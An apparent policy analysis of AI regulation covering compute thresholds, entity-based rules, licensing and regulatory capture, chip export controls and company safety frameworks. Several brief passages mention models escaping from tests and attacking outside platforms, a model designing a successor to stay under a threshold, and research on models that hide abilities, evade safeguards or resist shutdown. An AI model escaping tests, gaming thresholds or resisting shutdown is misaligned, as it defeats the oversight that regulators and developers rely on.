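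New York's $100 million test would have adjusted to these prices automatically. At the starting rates, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, so at first any model trained with over 10²⁶ operations would also have cost more than $100 million. If prices fell by 27 percent a year, $100 million would buy 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations after five years, and a company that trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ would be exempt. A cost test raises the effective compute threshold without a vote, but it also exempts more capable models if algorithms improve at the same time.

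### How many models and companies

The best public list of large models, from Epoch AI, runs to the middle of 2025. Epoch identified 33 models from 12 developers that it thought had taken at least 10²⁵ operations to train, which is the European threshold, and another 22 that it couldn't rule out. Only two of its estimates were above 10²⁶, for xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and it called the estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative. The European threshold therefore already reached well beyond the few leading laboratories, to developers such as the Saudi oil company Aramco and the French company Mistral.

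The forecast Maldonado cites for notable models above 10²⁶ comes from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which gives a wide range around it.

| Scenario | Above 10²⁶ by 2027 | Above 10²⁶ by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 |

The median scenario assumes that the largest training run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, which would require a $200 billion computing cluster by 2030. In the conservative scenario, investment stops growing once the clusters already under construction are finished. Even then, more than 60 models would exceed the threshold, so it will probably cover more models over time unless it is raised.

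These figures are of limited use for predicting opposition because they count models rather than the companies that might lobby against the laws. If twelve developers released 20 large models each, the count would reach 240, but there would still be only twelve potential opponents. Epoch AI also leaves out obscure models and versions built on an earlier training run, so the laws could cover more models than it counts.

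More recent evidence suggests that the forecast may be too high for at least one leading developer. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish said that people had generally overestimated the computation used to train the company's models. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some took far fewer, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026).

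### Capable models under the line

McCandlish added that some of the models below 10²⁶ had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. A law meant for the most powerful models therefore doesn't apply to some of them. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification that the figure includes training done after a model's initial training. SB 53 counts that training too, so a stricter reading of the law wouldn't cover these models. A commenter on the post points out that "most" means Anthropic's largest models, such as Fable, could still be above the threshold.

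SB 53 requires a large developer to have a safety framework for its frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but not for its other models. If Fable is over the threshold and a highly capable Opus model is under it, Anthropic must have a framework for Fable but not for Opus. The duty to report incidents likewise covers only frontier models, although the law encourages reports about others. McCandlish said that relying on the compute threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. SB 53's narrow definition of a reportable incident might have excluded it anyway, but an incident involving a model below the threshold doesn't have to be reported however much damage it does.

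Critics of compute thresholds had predicted something like this. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point to OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024 as California was deciding the fate of SB 1047. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to make o1 work through a problem before answering, and it performed better on many tasks when it had more time to do so. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 counts the computation used for reinforcement learning toward its threshold, but not the computation a model uses each time it answers.

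Compute thresholds also raise the question of whether a system of dozens or hundreds of small models working in parallel is less dangerous than one large model just because each small model took less compute to train. No compute threshold in current laws deals with that case well.

The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold, and Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that it be 10²⁵ for large developers' models. Anthropic thinks this change would affect it more than most of its competitors, because it believes it trains more efficiently and so has more capable models between the proposed threshold and the present one. Outsiders can't check this, since developers usually keep their training totals secret. If Anthropic is right, the present threshold exempts some of its models while covering equally capable ones from less efficient developers.

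A lower threshold would still go out of date. If developers needed half as much computation each year to reach a given level of ability, a hypothetical rate, then a level that takes 8 × 10²⁵ operations to reach today would take 10²⁵ in three years and fewer after that. McCandlish expects this progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms.

Other measurements also have problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. It would therefore miss much of what made o1 important. A law could instead apply to any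 model that shows dangerous abilities, but Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would give developers a reason not to look for them.

### Whether the number is easy to check

Training computation is easier to establish than dangerousness, and a developer usually knows roughly how much a run will use before it begins. Outsiders have a much harder time estimating it. Epoch AI tested a method that estimates computation from benchmark scores on models whose totals it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The true figure for a model estimated at 6 × 10²⁵ operations could therefore be above or below California's threshold.

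Inspectors with access to a company's records could do better, but they would first need to know what to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several difficulties:

- A developer may use one model to write training data for another. The law has to settle whether that computation counts toward the second model.
- Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, so some of the work happens twice.
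- A model that kept learning after release would keep adding to its total.
- A model above the threshold might discover a design that lets its successor stay below it.

A regulator could answer all of these questions. But New York and California might answer them differently even though their laws use the same words, and each answer gives a company close to the threshold something to dispute. SB 53 adds to the difficulty by counting compute used for fine-tuning and other material changes, so a model might cross the threshold months after its first release. The threshold is easy to check when a model is far above or below it, as most are. The difficult disputes would involve models near it, and falling prices and better algorithms both affect how many of those there are.

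### Opponents and defenders

A threshold can draw opposition because people expect it to cover more models over time, even before it does. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, perhaps the most common criticism of SB 1047's threshold was that it would cover far more than frontier models as computation got cheaper. The bill's sponsors responded by adding a test of $100 million in computing costs, but the governor vetoed it anyway. SB 53 used company revenue instead and became law. It also required less of developers, so its passage can't be credited to the revenue test alone.

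If SB 53 does come to cover more developers, it may provoke less anger than its critics expect, because developers with less than $500 million in revenue have fairly light duties. They must report incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. Much of this would appear in ordinary product documentation. Only larger companies must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. A backlash would become more likely if the Legislature later added expensive duties for every developer above the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations.

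Small companies could still have more political influence than their costs would suggest. A start-up with 30 employees is a more sympathetic witness at a hearing than a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and large developers that want repeal would welcome its testimony.

So far, the debate in California has changed more because of what the threshold misses than because the threshold has spread. On 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations for strengthening its rules, after dozens of incidents in which models had escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. The recommendations include state-written standards, independent testing at every stage of development, and a power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Supporters of regulation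 have responded to the law's gaps by seeking a stronger law rather than losing interest, as Jacobs and Weaver would expect when a policy's defects are clear and the policy is easy to replace.

The remedy could revive the opposite problem. The governor's office describes the proposed standards as rules that all AI companies must follow. If the Legislature applies them to every company, it will end the exemption that has kept most of the industry out of the fight.

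A legislature will also usually find it easier to raise a threshold that covers too much than to lower one that covers too little. Raising it frees some companies from a duty, and few voters would notice the loss, whereas lowering it burdens companies that were exempt and will know who is responsible. Anthropic's support for a lower threshold is a useful exception, but it may not last, and newly covered companies may not share it.

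### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose to avoid most of these problems by regulating large developers as organizations. Their sample clause would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or planned to in the current one. They estimated in 2025 that five to ten American companies were developing AI at the frontier.

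They compare AI developers to banks. Regulators can examine a pill because a drug company can't usually make it more dangerous after shipping it. But a bank's products can become risky overnight if something goes wrong inside the bank, so regulators supervise the whole business. Similarly, an AI developer might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from spies, or use a badly behaved model to build its next one. A regulator couldn't learn much about either problem from the amount of computation behind a particular model.

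The proposal deals well with the problem Anthropic disclosed, because it would cover a company's small models along with its large ones. It would also need revising less often, since the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the technology. But it would miss a small company with a dangerous model. If a run of 10²⁶ operations costs $29 million in five years, a company could pay for one with less than 3 percent of the spending that triggers the rule. In SB 53, the California Legislature found that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

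SB 53's revenue test is a partial version of the same idea, but revenue is a worse guide than spending. A start-up with billions from investors and no product to sell would escape the heaviest duties, while Aramco would face them because of its oil sales alone if it trained a model above the compute threshold. The spending test handles both cases better, though companies would argue about which research counted as general-purpose AI.

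A dollar figure also goes out of date. Epoch AI observed in 2025 that AI revenue had recently been growing about threefold a year. At that rate a company with $50 million in revenue would pass $500 million in its third year. Unless the Legislature raises the figure or growth slows, the revenue test only delays the rule's spread to more companies.

A high company threshold leaves the rule facing the kind of opposition that Olson thought most effective, a few rich companies that each have a lot at stake. The House draft would raise the stakes further, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, as Roll Call reported. But how strongly a company objects also depends on how much the rule costs relative to its business. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 4 percent of revenue for a company that has just reached $500 million, and 0.1 percent for one with $20 billion. The company just over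 the threshold has much more reason to fight, and the leading companies may even benefit if the cost holds it back. Raising the threshold would therefore exempt the companies with the most reason to fight and leave those that can most easily afford to comply.

The largest developers haven't formed a united opposition either, as the rival campaign networks of 2026 showed. Their common burden under SB 53 was too small to outweigh their disagreements. That could change if the state gained the power to shut down their models or limit how they use AI to build new ones, as the November recommendations propose. A company test would then put the whole burden on the few organizations best able to fight the law, and the exempt companies would have no more reason to defend it than to attack it.

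## Licensing and approval before release

A rule that covers only the richest developers has strong opponents and no obvious defenders. Licensing, which requires developers to get an authority's approval before they release a model, might turn those opponents into defenders. Companies with approval face less competition from those without it, so they earn more. They would lose that extra income if the legislature abolished licensing, and they are rich enough to fight to keep it. If this argument is right, licensing should sustain itself better than any other instrument, whether or not it makes anyone safer.

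### Why license holders might defend the system

In 1971, the economist George Stigler made the classic argument that regulation is something companies want and politicians can supply in return for votes and money. Many economists had assumed that governments regulate an industry to protect the public from it. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) quotes Stigler's conclusion that regulation "is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit.

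Control over who may enter the market is especially valuable to an established company. Stigler pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly between American states and had not approved any new major airline since 1938. Most of the established airlines opposed opening the market when Congress considered it in the 1970s, as his theory would predict. Their support may have prolonged the system, but Congress opened the market in 1978, after economists and consumer advocates had persuaded members of both parties that passengers were paying too much.

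A company can also gain from a rule that leaves entry formally open. It accepts a higher cost because the rule hurts its competitors more, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. A compliance cost of $50 million a year is 0.1 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion, and half of revenue for one that earns $100 million. A start-up that normally keeps a fifth of its revenue as profit would need $250 million in revenue for its profit to cover the cost.

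A license requirement could become self-reinforcing because an established developer has more reason to support it after paying the up-front costs. Suppose a license costs the developer $50 million in the first year, including $40 million for laboratories and training that it won't have to buy again. Suppose also that without the requirement, start-ups would take $100 million a year of its profit. Before the law passes, the developer can expect to gain 100 − 50, or $50 million, in the first year. Once it has paid the one-time costs, repeal would save it only $10 million a year, so the requirement is worth 100 − 10, or $90 million a year.

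The result depends on the $100 million. If a developer's serious competitors are as rich as it is, as with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, they will all get licenses, and each will have paid $50 million without excluding any of the others.

Waiting for approval is also expensive, and it costs larger companies more. The table is based on the assumptions that a new model would raise a developer's revenue by 10 percent and that approval takes 60 days.

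| Annual revenue | $50 million cost as a share of revenue | Revenue lost during the wait |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 50% | $1.6 million |
| $500 million | 10% | $8.2 million |
| $50 billion | 0.1% | $822 million |

For the largest developer, the wait costs about 16 times as much as compliance. Even if only a fifth of the lost revenue were profit, the loss would exceed the $100 million the developer gains from weaker competition. The developer might recover some of the money later, especially if its rivals also had to wait. But a large developer could reasonably support a quick, expensive license and oppose a slow one, because the quick one favors large companies much more.

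A rule that openly served established companies would be hard to defend in public, so those companies benefit from allies with better motives. The economist Bruce Yandle named such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983. Baptists in the American South campaigned for moral reasons to ban liquor sales on Sundays. The ban also suited bootleggers, who could sell illegal liquor that day without competition from shops. Politicians could please both groups while defending the ban only on moral grounds.

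In AI, safety advocates would be the Baptists, and a developer hoping to exclude its rivals would be the bootlegger. Together they could get a law passed, but the advocates would want tests that catch dangerous models, while the developer would want tests that its rivals can't afford. The developer will probably have more experts taking part than the advocates when an agency settles the details.

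### Capture

The developer in the example would pay up to $90 million a year to keep the license requirement even if the tests no longer detected anything dangerous, because the requirement keeps out start-ups. A licensing system could therefore last even after it stopped protecting the public, much like the useless audits in Coate and Morris's model.

Capture means bending a regulator or rule to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues use the word only when an outcome goes against the public interest and industry influence caused it. This excludes bad rules that legislators wrote unaided and lobbying that improves a rule. Under this definition, companies can also capture a policy by weakening or preventing it.

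Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. None of them worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The table lists the channels of influence they mentioned most often.

| Channel | Interviews | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 of 17 | Presenting company safety policies as the model for regulation; warning that rules would help China |
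| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners, lobbying through trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding laboratories and supplying the computing power that researchers need |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about training data; publicizing favorable uses |
| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to executives' technical expertise or fame |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |

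Most of the experts feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those were doubtful. One thought developers had no reason to build barriers because their products weren't yet commercially successful. That reason no longer holds. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic has had two consecutive profitable quarters and talks of a potential market worth $30 trillion. The other expert said barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. That still makes sense for the most powerful models, since a $50 million license would add only 5 percent to the cost. It is less convincing for a start-up that adapts someone else's model.

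According to a former congressional staffer, large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they spend nothing extra while their competitors have to catch up. This is very close to raising rivals' costs.

Most of the experts didn't think companies had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues didn't choose the experts at random, and the experts were describing a period when the United States had no general AI law to enforce, so the study is better evidence of how companies influence the writing of rules than of how they would treat a licensing agency. Some of the experts did expect more staff to move between government and industry once rules existed, because the officials who wrote the first ones would be valuable to hire. An agency would then be training people who would later work against it, or at least giving its staff a reason not to offend future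 employers.

A licensing law could keep entry open by exempting small developers, charging fees in proportion to revenue, and setting a deadline for each decision. These measures would reduce the risk of capture, but they would also remove the reason to expect the system to last, which is that license holders profit from defending it. If start-ups could enter freely and took $95 million of the established developer's profit, the license requirement would protect only the other $5 million. The developer would still spend $10 million a year on compliance, so it would favor repeal.

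To guard against capture, Wei and colleagues also suggest more technical expertise in government, independent funding for researchers, stricter limits on the jobs officials can take after leaving government, and earlier access to policymaking for groups outside the industry. Their interviewees mostly doubted that transparency alone would be enough. Someone has to use the published information, and few members of the public have much reason to read a licensing agency's minutes.

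Large AI companies have often fought the rules that Stigler's theory predicts they would want, which is a more serious problem for the theory. According to Wei and colleagues, companies tried to weaken the EU's AI Act by raising its compute threshold and widening its exemption for open-source models. American trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and many companies that supported regulation in public were much less supportive in private. This makes the largest developers less likely to turn licensing into a cartel, and also less likely to protect it from repeal.

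Dickinson would avoid the problem by leaving new technologies mostly to general law, such as liability for causing harm, which gives no company a license to protect. That works fairly well for injuries a court can trace and a company can pay for, but much less well for a disaster that would bankrupt the developer, because a developer that can't pay the full damages has too little reason to prevent the disaster.

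### Dean Ball's argument about a model regulator

An agency might also find supporters outside the industry. Dean Ball, who later cowrote the proposal to regulate large developers as organizations, argued in 2024 that an agency overseeing AI models would probably drift toward serving people who feel threatened by AI. His essay, Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, uses the Frontier Model Division that SB 1047 would have created in California. The division would have had no power to approve models. It would have received safety certifications from developers and kept them on file. The argument runs as follows:

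1. Within ten or twenty years, AI will threaten the income of politically powerful groups such as teachers, doctors and lawyers.
2. Regulators respond to pressure from such groups, or from politicians who depend on them.
3. If AI disasters are rare, an agency created to prevent them will have little to do and will look for ways to prove its value.
4. General-purpose models will power the products that threaten these groups, so the agency will already oversee the right companies.
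5. It will use vague safety standards to investigate those companies, and legislators will reward it with more staff and authority.

Ball imagines parents taking their children out of public schools to teach them with AI, and teachers' unions asking whether the software is biased or follows the state curriculum. The division has no authority over schools, but it can reread a developer's certification, decide that the safety margin wasn't reasonable, and help bring a lawsuit. In the version of the bill Ball examined, it could also change the compute threshold for models fine-tuned from covered ones. He saw nothing to stop it from setting that threshold low enough to cover nearly every model used in education.

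This would harm AI developers, so it would not be capture as defined above. It would give the agency an organized group that benefits from its existence, which most safety regulators lack, though the group would value the agency for something other than safety.

Nobody can test the full prediction, because legislators removed the division from SB 1047 before they passed the bill, and the governor vetoed what remained. The premise about threatened groups looks sound, because teachers' unions helped pay for one of the campaign networks that opposed the AI industry in the 2026 elections. But the unions worked through elections, and other groups have more direct options than an AI agency. The state boards that already license doctors and lawyers have a stronger claim to decide what software may do in a clinic or a courtroom.

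The idea of an idle agency has proved less accurate. By November 2026 models had escaped from tests and attacked outside platforms dozens of times, so the division would have had plenty of work. California did propose widening its powers that month, but in response to those incidents. SB 53 also divides its duties among the Office of Emergency Services, the attorney general and the Department of Technology, which can all justify their budgets without an AI disaster. New York's AI oversight office is closer to what Ball had in mind, but it has barely started work.

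The weakest step in Ball's argument is the one from pressure to enforcement. A court would have to accept that a tutoring program posed a catastrophic risk, and Ball concedes that the division would at first lack authority over questions like the curriculum. His argument therefore depends on legislators expanding the agency's powers, and legislators willing to do that could give the same powers to the education department. The AI agency matters only if its staff, expertise and access to company records make the expansion easier, which they probably would to some extent.

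Lawmakers could reduce the danger by defining the harms narrowly and keeping control of the thresholds. But legislatures are slow to update thresholds, so this protection against drift makes the rule more likely to go out of date.

A reader of the essay made a different objection. If an AI scandal broke out in a state with no AI agency, the reader argued, politicians would write a new law in a panic, and it would probably be broader than the one Ball feared, with the same bad incentives. A small agency might absorb that pressure, but a big enough scandal would produce a new law either way.

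### The proposals of 2026

The largest developers now ask for the government to have the kind of power that companies resisted in the EU. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five elements for a federal law: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the laboratories, speed limits on using AI to build better AI, and control over the pace of the most advanced models. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block a training run or a release. Amodei still opposes a pause in AI development, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

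David Sacks, who cochairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture". He wrote that the duties impose fixed costs that a big laboratory can absorb, especially if it sells a single family of models. A company that makes many small custom models might have to pay for an assessment of each one. If an assessment cost $1 million, a developer with three large models would pay $3 million, while a much smaller company with 50 custom models would pay $50 million.

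The strength of the criticism depends on which companies the law covers. In October Sacks had attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written, which set a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his prediction that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He has a point if the threshold is the only test, because falling prices could cut the cost of such a training run to about $3 million within five years. But a revenue test like the one in SB 53 would keep most start-ups out. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that anyone can download and modify, so exempting them carries some risk.

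The 60- to 90-day wait could help or hurt the leading developer, depending on which models trigger it. Suppose a rival is three months behind. If both have to wait 75 days after each new model, the law protects the leader's three-month lead. If only the most advanced model triggers the wait, the rival makes up most of the gap during a single wait. A leader would have a commercial reason to support the first version and oppose the second.

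Karpf agrees that the race is dangerous and that regulation can change companies' incentives. He objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race it wants to slow down. Amodei acknowledges the suspicion in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he writes that Anthropic has argued for regulation even when people accused it of seeking regulatory capture. In November he disclosed that the company had postponed releases and delayed training its next model by six weeks. That is some evidence of sincerity, because a company that only wanted to keep competitors out would have no reason to slow itself down, but lawmakers can't judge from it whether the rules Anthropic prefers would be good ones.

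The charge of capture is premature by Wei and colleagues' definition. Anthropic is plainly trying to influence a law, but Congress hasn't passed one, so there is no outcome to compare with the public interest. Wei and colleagues also warn that companies accuse others of capture when it suits them. One firm they cite is Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders later became main donors to the campaign network that wants light regulation.

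OpenAI's position is harder to place. VandeHei and Allen report that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want shared limits on how capable AI may become, and want laboratories to prove their safeguards before they cross the next threshold. If a government enforced this, it would be close to a licensing system. Yet Brockman is another main donor to the same network.

The Senate draft from September would let the government block releases but would not create a license. Stan reports that a company could challenge the decision in federal court, and that negotiators hadn't settled how much power the government would have and were arguing over who would run the safety tests. The bill would cover only the most advanced models, which among American companies meant those of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

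A blocking power is less likely than licensing to sustain itself. No company would hold a license that repeal would make worthless, so no company would have the $90 million reason to defend the system. The burden of acting would also fall on the government, because an official would have to single out a product, explain the decision, and defend it in court against one of the richest companies in the world. Officials might use the power so rarely that companies stopped expecting it, and the law could then survive for decades because nobody found it worth repealing.

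The developers' support might help win over President Trump, who has dismissed calls for regulation, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. But one of Trump's advisers is telling him that the plan is a scheme to protect the developers.

### Chip export licenses

The longest-running AI licensing system, which covers chip exports to China, works in almost the opposite way to Stigler's theory. The license requirement limits Nvidia's sales in China and leaves more of that market to Huawei, its main Chinese rival. The companies that apply for licenses therefore want the system weakened, and a company that benefits from it is unlikely to get policymakers in Washington to listen.

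Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the export controls a failure in May 2025 and said that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. He pressed Nvidia's case in a meeting with President Trump in July, and within days the company announced it could resume sales of the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with earlier limits.

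| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The license requirement extends to the H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | The Commerce Department drops a planned worldwide system of chip licenses | Looser |
| August 2025 | H20 licenses resume, with 15% of revenue going to the government | Looser |
| December 2025 | Trump agrees to allow sales of the more powerful H200 for a 25% share | Looser |
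| November 2026 | A new rule extends licensing to overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

The system's defenders resemble Yandle's alliance. They are officials and members of Congress concerned with national security, and American AI developers with Chinese competitors. Amodei, for example, wants the United States to maintain export controls. This alliance has helped keep the license requirement in force for four years without the license holders' support. It has had much less control over how officials used their discretion.

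In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records of licenses covering 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that exporters had requested. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that the buyers included Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, all on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. The department added some buyers to the list only after they had been approved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and that the records mark them "Approved, not shipped". The records show how willing officials were to grant licenses, but not how many chips China received.

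Pressure to approve sales also came from inside the agency. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the official in charge of export licensing pushed his staff to speed up H200 approvals. Whether this was capture depends on whether the sales harmed the public, which the two sides dispute. The official was also carrying out the president's policy. The episode shows how a government can loosen a licensing system without changing the law. The committee's release of the records suggests that legislators can monitor such decisions, but it came six months after the last approval.

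The revenue share gives the government a financial stake as well. *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (Political Wire, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that the Nvidia approvals were part of the plan to allow sales in exchange for a cut. At a 25 percent share, $2.4 billion of sales would bring in $600 million. The government can collect that money only if it keeps the license requirement and approves the sales. An official who cared only about revenue would oppose repeal but grant as many licenses as possible, so the requirement would last but no longer restrict many sales.

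In the latest change, however, the Commerce Department moved on 16 November to tighten controls by requiring licenses for American chips sent to data centers abroad where Chinese companies had been able to rent them. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports that the rule takes effect in 90 days. But Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) carries a Wall Street Journal account that calls it a proposed rule, covering Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil.

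It came days after Huang resigned over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that Nvidia supplies, and the Journal linked the two. If the Journal is right, the terms of the licenses depended heavily on one executive's standing in Washington. But the administration hasn't turned against chip sales in general. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same week that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

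#### Whether the controls created their own competition

Huang's more serious argument was that the controls undermine themselves. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia buys from Huawei, which then has more money and experience to make better chips. As Chinese chips improve, an American license matters less. In Greif and Laitin's terms, the strength of China's chip industry is a quasi-parameter. Frequent policy changes may make this worse, because Chinese buyers learn that they can't rely on American suppliers but can still buy American chips whenever the controls loosen, and use them while they develop their own.

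The trade has been fragile even with American permission. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reports that Nvidia stopped shipping its licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, after selling $2.4 billion worth in a quarter. Nvidia also left Chinese data center sales out of its next forecast. This would be consistent with China being ready to do without Nvidia, but the halt could have other causes, including politics on either side. The requests to export 3.4 million chips point to strong demand, although companies may have asked for more than they needed, expecting officials to cut the number.

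Epoch AI's estimate from November 2026 suggests that Chinese suppliers are still far from replacing American ones. It found that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more power for the same work. The comparison covers only two sites, and China could spread its computing over many smaller ones. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the chip licenses and how much to the controls on chipmaking equipment, which limit what Huawei can produce.

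A large gap in 2026 is compatible with Huang's argument, which is that the controls are making the gap close faster. But the size of the gap affects how long self-undermining controls could remain useful. Suppose capacity at China's largest sites tripled every year while capacity at the largest American ones doubled. Starting from 7 percent, China would need between six and seven years to catch up. If the licenses are meant to preserve an American lead during a few critical years of AI development, they could do so even while building up a Chinese industry, provided that officials didn't approve enough sales to close the gap sooner.

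## Company safety frameworks

American officials loosened the chip controls by approving more licenses, without changing the rule. An AI developer has even more freedom with its safety framework, because it writes the rule, judges its own compliance and can publish a new version at any time. Unless a law makes it binding, a framework is a promise that rivals, staff and customers can see but no outsider can enforce.

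Company safety frameworks have become common. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with published policies, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

### What holds the promises up

In the earlier example of two developers, breaking a safety rule yielded 5 once, mutual compliance yielded 3 a period and a breakdown yielded 1. Each developer had to put a weight of at least 0.5 on the future to keep the rule. Other people can lower that threshold by responding to a broken promise. Suppose some researchers would quit and some customers would leave, reducing the payoff from breaking the rule by 1.5, to 3.5. A weight of (3.5 − 3)/(3.5 − 1), or 0.2, is then enough.

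The pressure on companies to follow their safety frameworks is uneven. A bank that buys an AI system cares whether the model leaks the bank's data or exceeds its instructions, but has little reason to ask whether a stranger could use the same model to make a weapon. Fear of regulation restrains a company only while legislators seem likely to act. Staff know the most about what happens inside the company, but many also own shares that gain value if it moves quickly.

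A company has more to gain from breaking its own safety rules when a rival is ahead, or when its investors have paid for fast growth and would lose money in a pause. Anthropic anticipated the financial pressure in 2023, when it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop training if necessary.

Vague wording may do the most damage, because it removes the penalty without anyone breaking a promise. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, concludes that the policy "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI didn't specify how much assurance its safeguards must provide. If nobody can tell whether a company has kept its commitment, researchers have no clear point at which to quit, and the 1.5 in the example falls to zero.

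### How the frameworks changed

Anthropic modeled its first policy on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) described what a model could do and the precautions it required. Anthropic (2023) classified its models at the time as ASL-2 and promised to pause training or delay release whenever a model required stronger precautions than the company had in place. It would test models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which adjusts training computation for better methods, and at least every three months. It would also set warning thresholds low enough to leave a sixfold margin before models became dangerous.

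The table lists the main changes since then. Those to Anthropic's policy come from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Version | Added or strengthened | Weakened or removed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | A threshold for models that speed up AI research; written reports on capabilities and safeguards | Preset tests and the sixfold margin; testing every six months instead of three |
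| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | A threshold for models that help state weapons programs | The promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | | Protection against theft by sophisticated insiders, at ASL-3 |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Public safety roadmaps and risk reports | The promise to meet fixed standards whatever rivals do |
| Anthropic 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | An oversight trust can request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Fully unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff |
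| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Research on models that hide abilities, evade safeguards or resist shutdown | The "low" and "medium" risk levels; persuasion as a tracked risk |

Anthropic mostly replaced specific promises with disclosure and judgment. Some of this was reasonable, because its researchers found that fixed testing methods went out of date and that nobody could yet measure a sixfold margin with confidence. The May 2025 change is harder to judge. It narrowed the standard about a week before Anthropic first had to apply it, though Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that misuse through the public product was the larger danger.

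Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its safety framework separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It will grade itself against the public goals in its roadmap. Outside reviewers of its risk reports must have no financial interest in the company and can publish their disagreements.

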